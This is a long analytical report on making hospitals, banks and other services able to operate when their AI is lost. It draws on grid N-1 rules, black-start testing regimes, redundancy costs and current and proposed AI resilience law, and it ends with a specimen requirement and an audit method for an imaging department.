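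The nuclear figures count failed attempts, while the storm figures count plants that had any trouble over several days, so they measure different things. But the nuclear plants also keep their diesels warm, typically test them every month and store fuel on site. Their record shows that a rarely used machine can be dependable if its owner pays for its upkeep.

### How often to look for a hidden fault

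A fault in an idle backup stays hidden until a test or an emergency. Suppose faults occur at a constant rate λ (lambda), and a test at regular intervals of length T finds and repairs every one at once. The chance that the backup has broken by time t after a test is 1 - e^(-λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives:

average unavailability = 1 - (1 - e^(-λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, the result is close to λT/2, because a fault begins on average about halfway between two tests. The table uses an illustrative rate of 0.02 faults a month, or about one every four years.

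| Time between tests | Average chance that the backup is broken | Chance just before the next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1% | 2% |
| 3 months | 3% | 6% |
| 12 months | 11% | 21% |
| 36 months | 29% | 51% |

If the backup is tested every three years, it will more likely than not be broken by the next test, though its owner could still report that it passed the last one.

### What the formula leaves out

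The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, but most tests are less demanding than a real emergency. US hospitals usually run their emergency generators for 30 minutes a month, which is too short to show whether a generator can run for a day. In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded the basement of Bellevue Hospital in New York and disabled the pumps that supplied fuel to generators on the 13th floor. Staff carried fuel up the stairs, and the hospital later had to evacuate. A routine test would not have revealed the problem because the basement would have been dry.

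Suppose monthly tests find only 70 percent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until a full test every three years. At the same fault rate as before, the backup is broken about 11 percent of the time, which is no better than with one complete test a year.

Testing can also do harm. Repeated fast starts from cold wear out diesel engines, and in 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission encouraged plants to do fewer. People can forget to return equipment to its normal settings after a test. When the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant began in 1979, closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators. Workers had probably left them shut after a test two days earlier.

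Testing a backup can make it unavailable. If each test takes it out of action for a time D, its total unavailability is roughly λT/2 + D/T, where λ is the fault rate and T is the time between tests. This is lowest when T = √(2D/λ). With the same fault rate as before and tests that take half a day, the best interval is about 1.3 months, and the backup is unavailable 2.6 percent of the time. Weekly tests would raise that to more than 7 percent.

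The formula's most serious omission is timing. It gives an average over the whole year, but the cold that makes a grid need its black-start plants also makes them fail. A hospital could face the same problem if it lost its AI during a flu epidemic, when many of its standby staff are ill. Its planners should estimate how likely the fallback is to work on such a day instead of relying on a yearly average.

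### The testing rules for black-start plants

NERC's standard EOP-005-3, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, sets minimum intervals for testing and training:

| What | Minimum frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Start each black-start plant without help from the grid | Every three calendar years |
| Verify that the whole restoration plan works | Every five years |
| Train control-room operators in restoration | Every year |
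| Train plant staff who would carry out the start | Two hours every two calendar years |
| Train field crews who would have unusual tasks | Two hours every two calendar years |

The standard lets grid operators verify the whole plan by simulation and never requires them to practise it on real equipment. A companion standard, *Reliability Standard EOP-006-3*, requires the organisations that coordinate each region to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year.

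At the fault rate in the earlier table, a plant tested only every three years would be broken 29 percent of the time. Two hours of training every two years is very little for a task staff almost never perform. In the resuscitation trial described earlier, only 15 percent of those who practised once a year performed excellently at the end.

Texas requires more testing. FERC reports that each black-start plant there must start without power from the grid every year. Every three years it must energise a line and carry some load, and every five years it must start the largest motor of the next plant in the sequence. Some owners do more than required. One runs two or three extra tests a year and includes new employees, and another practises switching fuels every month in winter. But FERC warns that expanded tests can be a burden and may not be advisable if they would cut off power to homes.

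Several of the nine recommendations in NERC's November 2025 study would make tests more like a real emergency. NERC recommends that grid operators consider checking black-start plants before each winter, having dual-fuel plants start on their second fuel (in extreme cold if possible), and timing the switch between fuels. It also recommends that plant owners identify the parts used only during restoration and add cold-weather steps to their start-up instructions.

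Only three of the 11 regional coordinators required plants to keep a minimum amount of backup fuel, enough to run for 12 to 16 hours. NERC recommends that grid operators set or strengthen such minimums. It also recommends including extreme cold in simulator training, because it found no sign that existing simulations did so. The recommendations are not binding. The study relied largely on owners' reports about their own plants.

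### How an AI fallback stops working

A diesel generator can fail because a part wears out, but a fallback for an AI system is more likely to fail because someone changes something else in the organisation. Suppose a bank keeps its old fixed rules in case it loses the AI that screens payments. Over a year, two of the analysts who know the rules leave, another team adds a field to the payment records, and the IT department retires an old server. Each change is reasonable, but the rules can no longer process the records, and few people are left who could fix them.

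A fallback with many parts can break quickly even if each part is fairly reliable. Suppose it needs trained staff, working rules, readable data, valid logins and an up-to-date contact list. If each of these five fails unnoticed once every four years on average, the combined rate is about 0.1 faults a month. With a complete test every year, the fallback would be broken about 43 percent of the time. Testing every three months would reduce that to 14 percent, and testing monthly to 5 percent.

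The bank can also catch faults as they arise. Under EOP-005-3, the operator of a black-start plant must report within 24 hours any known change that affects the plant's role in the restart. Grid operators must also submit a revised restart plan for approval before they make a planned permanent change that would affect it. The bank could likewise refuse to approve a new payment format until someone has run it through the old rules.

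Frequent full tests would be expensive, so a service can combine cheap, narrow tests with an occasional complete one, as Texas does. This is one possible schedule for the bank:

| Test | How often | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the day's payments through the old rules automatically | Every night | Unreadable data and expired logins | Missing or unpractised staff |
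| Call the standby staff without warning | Every three months | Wrong numbers and slow arrivals | Whether they can do the work |
| Have one team work a shift without AI | Every three months | Lost skills and unclear instructions | Problems that appear only at full volume |
| Run the whole service without AI | Every year | Queues and teams competing for the same people | Problems that take weeks to develop |

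The nightly test checks the old rules against real payments without holding or releasing any payments, so it poses little risk to customers. It would have caught the new field in the payment records within a day.

### Running a department with the AI switched off

A full drill needs more planning because people depend on the service during the drill. In the imaging department described earlier, four radiologists have to read 36 urgent scans an hour without AI, and no urgent scan may wait more than 60 minutes. A fifth radiologist is on call, two hours away.

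The drill should take place during a busy period. Four radiologists who each read eight scans an hour can keep up with 30 urgent scans an hour but not 36, so a department with too few radiologists would still pass a drill held on a quiet morning. If a drill during a busy period would be too dangerous, the department can hold it at a quieter time and add old scans to the queue, marked so that nobody mistakes them for new ones.

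**Length.** In the earlier example, the urgent backlog peaked after two hours and took two more to clear, so a one-hour drill would end before the peak. The drill should last at least until the backlog is gone and the next shift has taken over. A full-day drill would also cover the night, when fewer people are on duty. A hospital is unlikely to rehearse a 19-day loss in full, but it can check on paper whether its rota would last that long.

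If managers know the date of a drill, they may schedule extra staff or ask the on-call radiologist to stay nearby. An unannounced drill gives a more accurate result but could endanger patients if the fallback fails. A department could start with announced drills and, once it passes them, announce only the month. Netflix, the video streaming company, built a program that shuts down some of its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A hospital could similarly hold unannounced drills when senior doctors are available.

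To protect patients during the drill, one senior radiologist can keep the AI running on a separate computer and step in if the others miss something dangerous. The department should disconnect everything else from the AI. Otherwise a hidden dependency, such as a program that sorts the queue by the AI's ranking, would keep working during the drill and fail in a real outage. The department should also delay the drill if an emergency is already under way.

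In a drill without AI, the department should record how long it takes to read the first scan, how many scans each person reads an hour, the longest wait for an urgent scan, and how many findings people miss. It should also record each time someone departs from the written plan. If a nurse phones a friend in another department to get the emergency password, the drill has revealed a fault even though the login worked. EOP-005-3 requires similar records of black-start tests, including how long the plant took to start and which requirements it failed to meet.

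Managers need to decide before the drill what counts as a failure, or they will be tempted to excuse a bad result. The drill fails if an urgent scan waits more than 60 minutes, if the radiologists miss more findings than the agreed limit, or if someone has to switch the AI back on to cope. Ending a drill early to protect a patient is the right decision, but it still counts as a failure. After a failure, the department should fix the cause and repeat the drill. Until the department passes, its contingency plan should treat the fallback as unavailable.

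The proposals described earlier for such drills include no results from a real drill, so the fault rates used here for AI fallbacks are guesses. A service would have to replace them with rates from its own records, including the faults it finds in the smaller tests.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a fallback works. If it passes ten in a row, its true chance of failing could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, and ten full drills would take a decade at one a year. The department can learn more by looking at how narrowly it passed. If four radiologists need to read nine scans an hour each and their average falls from 9.8 to 9.2 between drills, they have passed both but may well fail the next.

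## What redundancy costs and how much to buy

A department that fails a drill can hire more people, give its staff more practice or accept slower service during an outage. To choose, it has to compare what each option costs with the harm it prevents. Power grid operators have long made this comparison, and they publish what they spend.

### What grids pay for security

PJM operates the mid-Atlantic grid, where wholesale costs were about $67 billion in 2025. The figures below come from the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's market. The last column is for a home that uses 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, roughly the US average.

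| Payment | What it buys | Cost in 2025 | Share of total | Cost per home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronised reserve | Running plants that can quickly replace a loss | $151 million | 0.2% | $1.90 |
| Regulation | Constant small adjustments to hold the frequency steady | $309 million | 0.5% | $3.80 |
| Black start | Plants that can restart a dead grid | $51 million | 0.1% | $0.60 |
| Capacity | Enough plants to meet the highest demand | $10.6 billion | 15.8% | $131 |

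The first three services are cheap because they mostly use plants that already earn money by selling electricity. Keeping enough plants in existence costs far more. At the end of 2025, PJM's generating capacity was 18 percent above that year's peak demand. Most capacity payments go to plants needed to meet ordinary peaks, so only part of the $10.6 billion pays for redundancy. Similarly, a hospital can probably use staff who already do other useful work as a cheap standby, but keeping those staff employed is expensive.

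Security can also become more expensive without improving. PJM's capacity payments almost quadrupled from 2024 to 2025, while installed capacity grew by 2.5 percent. In the first half of 2026, frequency regulation cost $412 million, up from $126 million a year earlier, according to PJM (2026). The price of standby radiologists could rise in the same way if every hospital tried to hire them in the same year.

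In Britain, the largest expense in balancing the grid comes from limits on power lines. When the wind is strong in Scotland, the lines to the south cannot carry all the power, so the system operator, NESO, pays wind farms to produce less and other plants to produce more. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) gives a total balancing cost of £3.1 billion for the year to March 2026, and pv magazine's *Grid balancing costs up 10% in Great Britain* gives £2.7 billion for the previous year. Network constraints accounted for £303 million of the £373 million that NESO spent in March 2026.

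For June to November 2026, NESO forecast costs of about £14 million for restoration services, which prepare the grid for a restart, compared with almost £1.3 billion for constraints. The N-1 criterion accounts for part of the constraint bill, because operators keep room on the lines for power that would shift after a failure. The rest comes from having too few lines to carry the wind farms' power, and NESO's figures do not separate the two.

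In *Electricity transmission reliability*, Ovaere and Proost (2016) calculate that the N-1 criterion leaves 25 percent of line capacity unused in one example network and 33 percent in another.

### The value of lost load

To decide whether that spare capacity is worth its price, planners need to know what a power cut costs. The value of lost load is the estimated cost to customers of each unit of electricity not supplied. Economists estimate it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid a power cut, studying what they spend on protection, or adding up lost production. Ovaere and Proost assume €5,000 per MWh, which is dozens of times the usual wholesale price.

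Planners can then put expected damage in money:

expected damage = probability × power cut off × hours × value of lost load

In one of Ovaere and Proost's examples, five lines with a combined capacity of 4,000 megawatts (MW) carry 3,000 MW. If two fail, the other three can carry only 2,400 MW, so the operator has to cut off 600 MW. If each MWh not supplied costs customers €5,000, the cut costs them €3 million an hour. If the chance of both lines failing in a given hour is one in a million, the expected damage is €3, so a precaution that costs €100 an hour is not worth buying for that reason alone.

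A single average can mislead, because the damage depends on who loses power, when and for how long. The equivalent figure for an imaging department would be the average harm from delaying one urgent scan, and that harm varies just as much from patient to patient.

### The case against N-1

The N-1 criterion doesn't account for how likely a failure is or how much damage it would do. Planners have to guard against losing a line that fails once a century as fully as one that fails every winter. They can also ignore two lines that often fail together in storms, unless another rule covers them.

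*Value of Security Assessment* (Jayaweera, 2003) estimated how much the N-1 criterion leaves out. The study found the operating limits at which a 24-node test network barely met N-1, then simulated random failures at many points along those limits.

| Weather | Expected cost of outages in one hour, along the N-1 boundary |
| --- | --- |
| Fair | £400 to £11,000 |
| Average | £1,500 to £50,000 |
| Adverse | £25,000 to £1.5 million |

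An operator who relied on N-1 alone would consider all these hours equally secure. Jayaweera also built two cases that N-1 ranked in the wrong order. The expected loss was less than 6 MWh for the network that failed N-1 and about 20 MWh for the one that passed. The example is contrived, since it gives one line a very high failure rate, but it shows that passing the test does not always mean a lower risk.

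Kirschen and Jayaweera (2007), in *Comparison of risk-based and deterministic security assessments*, argue that operators should measure risk by the expected cost of outages to consumers instead of using N-1. Engineers call this approach probabilistic, and they call N-1 deterministic because it gives a pass or fail without using probabilities.

Under Ovaere and Proost's rule, operators should send more power down the lines until the benefit of one more megawatt equals the expected damage it adds. Over the longer term, they should add lines until the cost of more capacity equals the damage it would prevent.

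Their main example has four lines with a combined capacity of 4,197 MW. N-1 would limit the flow to about 3,150 MW, but the best flow is 3,418 MW. On the example's assumptions, the extra power is worth about €1,840 an hour and adds about €1,410 an hour in expected damage. The net gain is about 3 percent of what the connection is worth. Other studies they cite found gains from 0.3 to 7.1 percent.

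The example also shows why such a crude rule works fairly well. Each line has a 0.02 percent chance of being out of service. With everything else unchanged, N-1 would give the best possible flow at any probability from about 0.04 to 0.8 percent. The rule is too cautious when the probability is below that range, as it is here, and too lax when it is above.

Heylen, Ovaere and colleagues (2018), in *A Multi-Dimensional Analysis of Reliability Criteria*, compared six rules on test networks. These are four of their results for a 24-node network. Cost includes the operator's actions and the damage to customers.

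| Rule | Cost, with N-1 as 100 | Minutes without power a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-1 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Weigh probabilities, but plan no power cuts | 89 | 0.3 |
| Weigh probabilities and allow power cuts | 81 | 14 |
| The same, with a limit on cuts for each group of customers | 88 | 0.3 |

Heylen and colleagues found that the cheapest rule cut costs by 19 percent, and 11 of those 19 points came without any extra power cuts. About 7 of the 11 came from replacing the N-1 list with a list of the most probable failures. The other 4 came from weighing the cost of precautions against the expected cost of fixing problems afterwards. An imaging department could save in the same way by calling in a radiologist when an outage starts instead of having one wait in the building every day. Heylen and colleagues warn that their numbers do not carry over to real grids, and on a five-node network the cheapest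 rule cut costs by 73 percent.

### The case for keeping N-1

An auditor can check an N-1 study by removing each component and looking at the result. An auditor checking a probabilistic study would also have to judge the failure rates, the value of lost load and the computer model. Jayaweera adds that operators under pressure want to know whether they need to act, and they cannot learn that from a percentage chance of collapse. Iceland's grid operator tried a probabilistic method in its control room, and Heylen and colleagues report that the staff complained they could not see why the risk had gone up.

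N-1 can also be fairer than a rule that minimises total cost, which cuts off the customers with the lowest value of lost load first. On the five-node network under stress, that rule made power cuts much more unequal. A bank that processed its largest delayed payments first would similarly leave its poorest customers waiting longest, even though a late wage payment may hurt them most.

Grid operators can keep most of the simplicity of the N-1 rule while correcting its worst errors. Ovaere and Proost suggest adding likely double failures to the contingency list, dropping single failures that are very rare or nearly harmless, and adjusting the list as the weather changes. They also report that the Dutch regulator requires N-1 during maintenance unless the costs exceed the benefits. Switzerland's operator, Swissgrid, plans to go further and use probabilities from planning to real-time operation,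 according to *Risk based probabilistic system security assessment* (2026).

Services that rely on AI have a stronger reason than grids to start with the simple rule, because they have much less data on failures. In the earlier calculation for two AI providers, the expected time without AI rose from 1.7 to 27 hours a year as the share of failures common to both rose from 1 to 30 percent. A manager who wanted to avoid paying for a standby could pick the low figure, and an auditor would not have the data to prove it wrong.

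A sensible compromise is to require the minimum service level after any single loss, however unlikely, and to use expected damage to make the remaining choices, such as how to meet the minimum most cheaply and whether to buy protection beyond it.

### Growing demand uses up the margin

Extra capacity is soon used. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, compare this to widening a road, which relieves congestion until more traffic arrives. Ovaere and Proost reach a similar conclusion. If N-1 allows four lines to run at 75 percent of capacity, adding capacity lets more power through, but operators soon run the larger system at 75 percent too. Customers get cheaper electricity but not necessarily fewer power cuts.

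Ren and colleagues simulated a 118-node network as demand grew. At each step, lines failed at random and the failures could spread. They strengthened any line that would overload after one of ten severe single failures. Once the network reached a steady pattern, 11.4 percent of simulated events still led to load shedding. That load shedding is consistent with the network meeting N-1, because several lines could fail at once.

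They also tested a policy of strengthening lines only after they had failed in an event that cut off customers. This led to more small power cuts than N-1 but almost the same pattern of large ones. Under N-1, the lines were on average 41 percent less heavily loaded, and the network had about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it supplied. In this model, the extra capacity mainly prevented small power cuts. The model leaves out voltage problems, faulty protection equipment and human error, so it is weak evidence for abandoning N-1 on a real grid.

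Safer AI could similarly lead services to rely on it more heavily. If a supplier cuts its outages from 88 hours a year to 44, but a hospital responds by using the AI for three times as much urgent work, the expected harm rises by half. The simulation cannot show how likely this is, because its demand grows at a fixed rate however reliable the grid becomes. A hospital can guard against it by treating each new use of AI as extra load on the standby and checking that the standby could handle it.

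### Pricing the imaging department's standby

Without AI, the four radiologists in the imaging example can read 32 scans an hour when they are out of practice, four fewer than the 36 urgent scans that arrive each hour. The prices here are invented and apply to the ten busiest hours of each day, or 3,650 hours a year. The AI is out for 30 of those hours.

A fifth radiologist would cost $500,000 a year. Without one, the department delays four urgent scans in each outage hour, or 120 a year. The hire would therefore cost about $4,200 per delay avoided, which is worthwhile if the average delay does at least that much harm.

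The department could instead have the four radiologists practise without AI for 10 percent of their hours, or 365 hours each a year. During practice they read 10 scans an hour instead of 15, so together they read 7,300 fewer scans a year. If an outside company reads those scans for $50 each, the practice costs $365,000. If it restores the unaided rate to 10 scans an hour, it prevents the same 120 delays and breaks even at about $3,000 per delayed scan.

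The general formula is:

break-even harm = yearly cost / (outage hours × scans delayed per hour × chance that the standby works)

| Outage hours a year | Fifth radiologist, always works | Fifth radiologist, works 70% of the time | Practice, always works | Practice, works 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $12,500 | $17,900 | $9,100 | $13,000 |
| 30 | $4,200 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $4,300 |
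| 100 | $1,300 | $1,800 | $900 | $1,300 |
| 190 | $660 | $940 | $480 | $690 |

The last row is a year with a single 19-day outage. An outage of that length once every 20 years would add 9.5 hours to the yearly average. The number of outage hours affects the answer more than anything else in the table, and the department knows less about it than about any other input.

Managers can judge whether $4,200 is a lot by converting it into a risk of death. US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, the fifth radiologist breaks even when one in 2,400 delayed scans would lead to a death.

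How the 30 hours are divided also matters. In a one-hour outage, the backlog reaches four scans, which four radiologists can read in under eight minutes. In a ten-hour outage, it reaches 40, and a new urgent scan waits 75 minutes, past the department's 60-minute deadline. Thirty short outages and three long ones both delay 120 scans, but the long ones do far more harm. A radiologist on call two hours away could prevent most of that harm for much less than $500,000.

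Once the department has bought one measure, the second is worth less. Suppose practice restores the rate in 70 percent of outages. A fifth radiologist then makes a difference only in the other 30 percent, preventing 36 delays a year instead of 120. The break-even harm for that post rises from $4,200 to about $13,900.

Both options could cost more than estimated here. One person cannot work 3,650 hours a year, so the department may need two people to fill the post, which would double the post's break-even harm. Practising on recorded scans puts no patient at risk but produces no useful readings, so the department would lose 21,900 readings, worth about $1.1 million, over the same practice hours. Recorded scans are affordable only if the radiologists can keep their skills with far less than 365 hours of practice a year.

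But both options also help when there is no outage, for example by catching more of the AI's mistakes. Managers should subtract the value of these benefits from the yearly cost before calculating the break-even harm.

### Why firms may buy too little

The outside company's standby seems much cheaper, at $6,000 a year for reading 120 urgent scans, but the company may be unable to help every hospital that has lost the same AI, especially if its own radiologists use that AI too. Each hospital that relies on shared help leaves less for the others and does not pay for the harm this causes them.

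A firm may also bear only part of the damage from its own outages. Suppose a bank can pay $2 million a year for a standby that works during a major AI outage, which happens once every ten years on average. Without the standby, each such outage would cost the bank $10 million and its customers another $30 million. The standby therefore prevents an average of $4 million in losses a year, but only $1 million of that would fall on the bank, so a bank that considered only its own losses would not buy it.

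Competition also pushes firms to cut redundancy. A bank that dismisses its standby analysts can offer lower fees, and customers cannot see the difference until an outage. Its rivals then have to cut their own standby staff or accept lower profits. The managers who make the cuts may never face the consequences. If a major outage has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for three years has a 73 percent chance of leaving before one occurs.

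PJM avoids this race by spreading the cost of reserves and black-start plants across the companies that supply its customers. No supplier can undercut the others by refusing to pay its share. If every bank had to keep a standby, each would likewise have less to gain from cutting its own.

### When a requirement costs too much

A hospital with a fixed budget should compare a standby with the best other use of the money. If infection control could prevent one death a year for $500,000, the fifth radiologist would be the better use only if more than one in 120 delayed scans would otherwise lead to a death. The hospital should apply that threshold instead of one in 2,400, which is much easier to meet.

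A requirement can also do harm by delaying a better tool. Suppose unaided radiologists misread 5 percent of scans and the AI misreads 2 percent. At 60 scans an hour for 3,650 hours a year, the department reads 219,000 scans, so the AI would prevent about 6,570 errors a year. If the hospital put off the AI for a year because it could not afford a fifth radiologist, it would accept those errors to avoid 120 delayed scans.

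Hospitals can usually avoid that choice. When a department first adopts AI, its fallback costs little because it still has the staff and skills it used before. The cost comes later, when the department could save money by letting some of those staff go. A requirement that applies when hospitals cut their fallback would delay useful AI less than one that every hospital must meet before adopting AI.

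Small services would pay the most for their size. Adding one radiologist increases a team of four by 25 percent but doubles a team of one. Small hospitals that use different AI systems could reduce the cost by sharing a standby.

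## Writing the fallback requirement into rules

A legal requirement could stop hospitals and banks from saving money on fallbacks and leaving the public to bear the risk. Several existing laws cover AI safety, computer failures or emergency planning. None of those described here expressly requires a service to be able to work without AI, though the rules for banks come fairly close.

### The EU's AI Act

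Under Article 15(4) of the AI Act, a company that develops an AI system classed as high-risk must make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists redundancy as one way the company "may" achieve this, and the redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a company can comply without any backup.

Even a fail-safe plan would not keep a service running. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes such plans as mechanisms that let an AI system safely interrupt its own operation. A triage tool that shut down cleanly would fit that description, even if the emergency department then had no way to sort its patients. The hospital has its own duties, including suspending a high-risk system that it has reason to think dangerous, but the Act does not require it to have anything ready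 to take over.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. National Law Review puts credit assessment and critical infrastructure in the earlier group and medical devices in the later one, so the imaging department's AI would probably fall under the 2028 date. An AI already in use by then may never have to comply, because the rules cover existing systems only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

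The 2026 regulation normally does not treat AI used only for efficiency or convenience as a safety component, but it does if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A water company's pump-scheduling AI might qualify on that ground. Its developer would then face stricter design duties, but the regulation would not require the water company to keep pumping without the AI.

### Rules for banks

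The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, attaches its requirements to the service rather than to the AI. Article 11, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 11 DORA*, requires firms to have arrangements to ensure the continuity of their critical or important functions. They must test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year and after any substantive change to the systems behind those functions (Springlex, *Article 11 Response and recovery*). A technical standard reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans* (2024) also requires the plans to specify what triggers them. Firms must also look for single points of failure, according to the Dutch regulator's summary, AFM's *ICT risk management*.

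Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under DORA, so all of this applies to a bank's payment-screening model. But the bank could comply by using a second AI model, because DORA requires the function to continue and lets the bank decide how.

In the United Kingdom, a financial firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it could tolerate. It must stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. If a bank relies on one AI model to screen payments, with no alternative, and losing the model would stop payments for longer than the tolerance, the bank does not meet the rule. This is the nearest thing to an N-1 criterion for AI in current law. Its weakness is that the bank chooses both the tolerance and the scenarios, so it can leave out the loss of all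 its AI at once.

A separate British regime covers critical third parties, meaning suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, and regulators published the rules for them in November 2024. Shelby expects the list to include major AI and cloud companies. Designation would put resilience duties on the supplier, which may reduce outages, but it would not give any bank a fallback.

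### Hospitals and industrial plants

In the United States, the contingency rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, requires hospitals to plan how they will keep up the processes that protect electronic patient data while operating in an emergency. A hospital could meet that rule by securing its records and sending patients elsewhere. Perez reviewed this rule, the grid's cybersecurity standards on incident response and recovery, and a US handbook for bank examiners, and found that none of them requires the capacity to deliver the service without AI.

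Medicare's conditions for hospitals may be a better place for such a duty. They already require an all-hazards emergency plan and two exercises a year, so a regulator could require one of those exercises to assume the loss of AI.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise industrial plants to build in failsafes and keep people able to take over, and they warn that operators may lose manual skills. This is the most direct official advice on the problem, but it is not binding.

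### What the proposals would add

Shelby's ratings of how critical and how replaceable each AI system is put it in one of four tiers:

| Tier | AI system | What the firm should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Critical, with no fallback | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | Critical, but replaceable or with a reduced or non-AI path | Set limits for working without it and rehearse the switch |
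| 3 | Not critical, with no fallback | Watch that it does not become critical |
| 4 | Not critical and replaceable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The tiers show where to look first. A fallback that is documented but not in place counts as no fallback. A supplier that supports several minor uses gets its own assessment, since losing all those uses at once might be critical.

As a legal rule, though, the framework would have two gaps. Tier 2 would include both a bank whose only backup is a second AI supplier and a bank with trained analysts, although a failure common to both AI suppliers could stop the first bank and not the second. A firm can also stay in tier 1 indefinitely if its board accepts the risk. That may be reasonable when the firm's own money is at stake, but patients and account holders have no say in the board's decision.

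Perez's proposed duty would close the second gap, because a hospital or bank would owe the public a minimum service whatever its board preferred. Sector rules would set the level, since an interruption at a water company causes different harm from one at a bank. Perez would also require the supervising authority to keep a plan for working without the AI systems it might order someone to stop. The proposal does not specify how quickly the minimum service must start, how long it must last or how anyone would test it.

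The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July as H.R. 9917, would require large AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI appears only in a list of measures the Secretary must consider. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

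The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so hospitals would have no duties under it. After a shutdown order, the developer would have to tell its users as soon as practicable how the order might affect them. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill would therefore make sudden withdrawals easier to enforce, but it would give a hospital without a fallback little more than a notice.

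The proposal with the most practical detail would require chemical plants to prove they can run for 72 hours without AI. Console operators would have standing permission to declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist team. Each plant would set a target time for regaining stable manual control, such as 30 minutes, measure whether it met the target, and track what share of its staff had taken part in a drill. Nobody has reported trying the proposal in practice.

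### What grid regulation adds

Grid rules include the accountability and record-keeping requirements that these proposals lack. NERC's planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, names the organisations responsible and requires them to agree in writing who will do which study. They must keep dated evidence of their yearly assessments and corrective action plans for three calendar years. If the last audit was longer ago than that, the auditor can ask for other evidence covering the whole period since that audit.

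NERC and its regional bodies can enforce the standard through audits, spot checks, investigations, complaints and the companies' own reports of violations. Failing to complete the annual assessment is in the standard's most severe grade of violation. Under US law, penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

Planners must also send their results to neighbouring planners within 90 days and answer written comments. Under a similar duty, two hospitals using the same AI would find out if each planned to send patients to the other.

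But this standard mostly penalises missing or incomplete studies. That works fairly well for a grid, because planners can use physical laws to calculate how it will respond to losing a line. There is no equally good model of how tired radiologists behave on the second night of an outage, so a fallback rule would need to rely more on drills, as the standard for black-start plants does.

### A specimen requirement

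The following rule is for the hypothetical imaging department. Its numbers would differ at a real hospital.

| Part of the rule | Specimen wording |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | The hospital plans for the sudden loss of every AI system that any one event could disable, and for an AI that keeps answering but makes more mistakes. |
| Minimum service | Radiologists read 36 urgent scans an hour, each within 60 minutes of its arrival. From the second day, they also read each routine scan by the end of the day after it arrives. They use no AI model and nothing else that the event would disable. |
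| Accuracy | Radiologists misread no more than 8 percent of recorded test scans. |
| Switching time | Unaided reading starts within 20 minutes of the AI's last answer or of an alarm about its accuracy. While the AI works, radiologists check at least six scans an hour without seeing its answers. |
| Duration | The hospital can keep this up for three weeks, with named staff on a rota. |
| Tests | Each radiologist reads recorded scans unaided every two months. The department works without AI once a year, through a busy period and a change of shift. It repeats the drill within 60 days if it fails, changes its AI supplier or cuts its reading staff. |
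| Evidence | The hospital keeps dated scan logs, individual reading rates and errors, call-out times and rotas for three years or until the next audit, whichever is later. |
| Exemptions | Only the regulator can grant one. It lasts at most a year, and the regulator publishes the reasons. Cost alone is not a reason. A hospital may postpone a drill during an emergency. |

A named executive would be responsible for compliance and would have 30 days after a failed drill to submit a plan to fix the problem.

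The 20-minute limit leaves some room within the 60-minute deadline. About 12 urgent scans would arrive before anyone started reading. Four radiologists who each read 10 scans an hour would need three hours to clear that queue because new scans would keep arriving, but no urgent scan would wait more than about half an hour.

The 8 percent limit leaves room for bad luck. A department that normally misreads 5 percent of scans would exceed it on a test of 200 scans only about one time in 40. With a 5 percent limit, the same department would fail many of its tests.

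The three-week duration is the expensive part of the requirement. It was chosen to cover a withdrawal like the one in June 2026, which lasted 19 days. During the ten busiest hours of a day, 600 scans arrive and the four radiologists can read 400. Reading the other 200 would take about 20 more radiologist-hours every day, so the rota needs two or three extra people per day unless the night staff have time to spare. If a regulator thought this too expensive, it could let routine scans wait longer, which would be a more honest concession than leaving the duration out.

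### How an auditor would judge it

The auditor would start with the hospital's list of events, pick the event that disables the most AI, and check what else it disables. If the radiologists' logins fail too, the hospital does not meet the rule, no matter how many radiologists it has.

The auditor could then check staffing by drawing 20 busy shifts at random from the past year and adding up the measured unaided reading rates of the people who worked each one. Four radiologists who read 10, 10, 9 and 8 scans an hour can read 37 in total, which is enough. If a newcomer who reads six had replaced one of the fastest two, the total would have been 33 and the shift would have failed. If one busy shift in ten falls short, a sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 10 percent for a single visit.

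The auditor would also phone the on-call staff without warning and compare the drill report with the times recorded by the imaging system. If a department has run several real drills and found nothing to fix, the drills were probably too easy.

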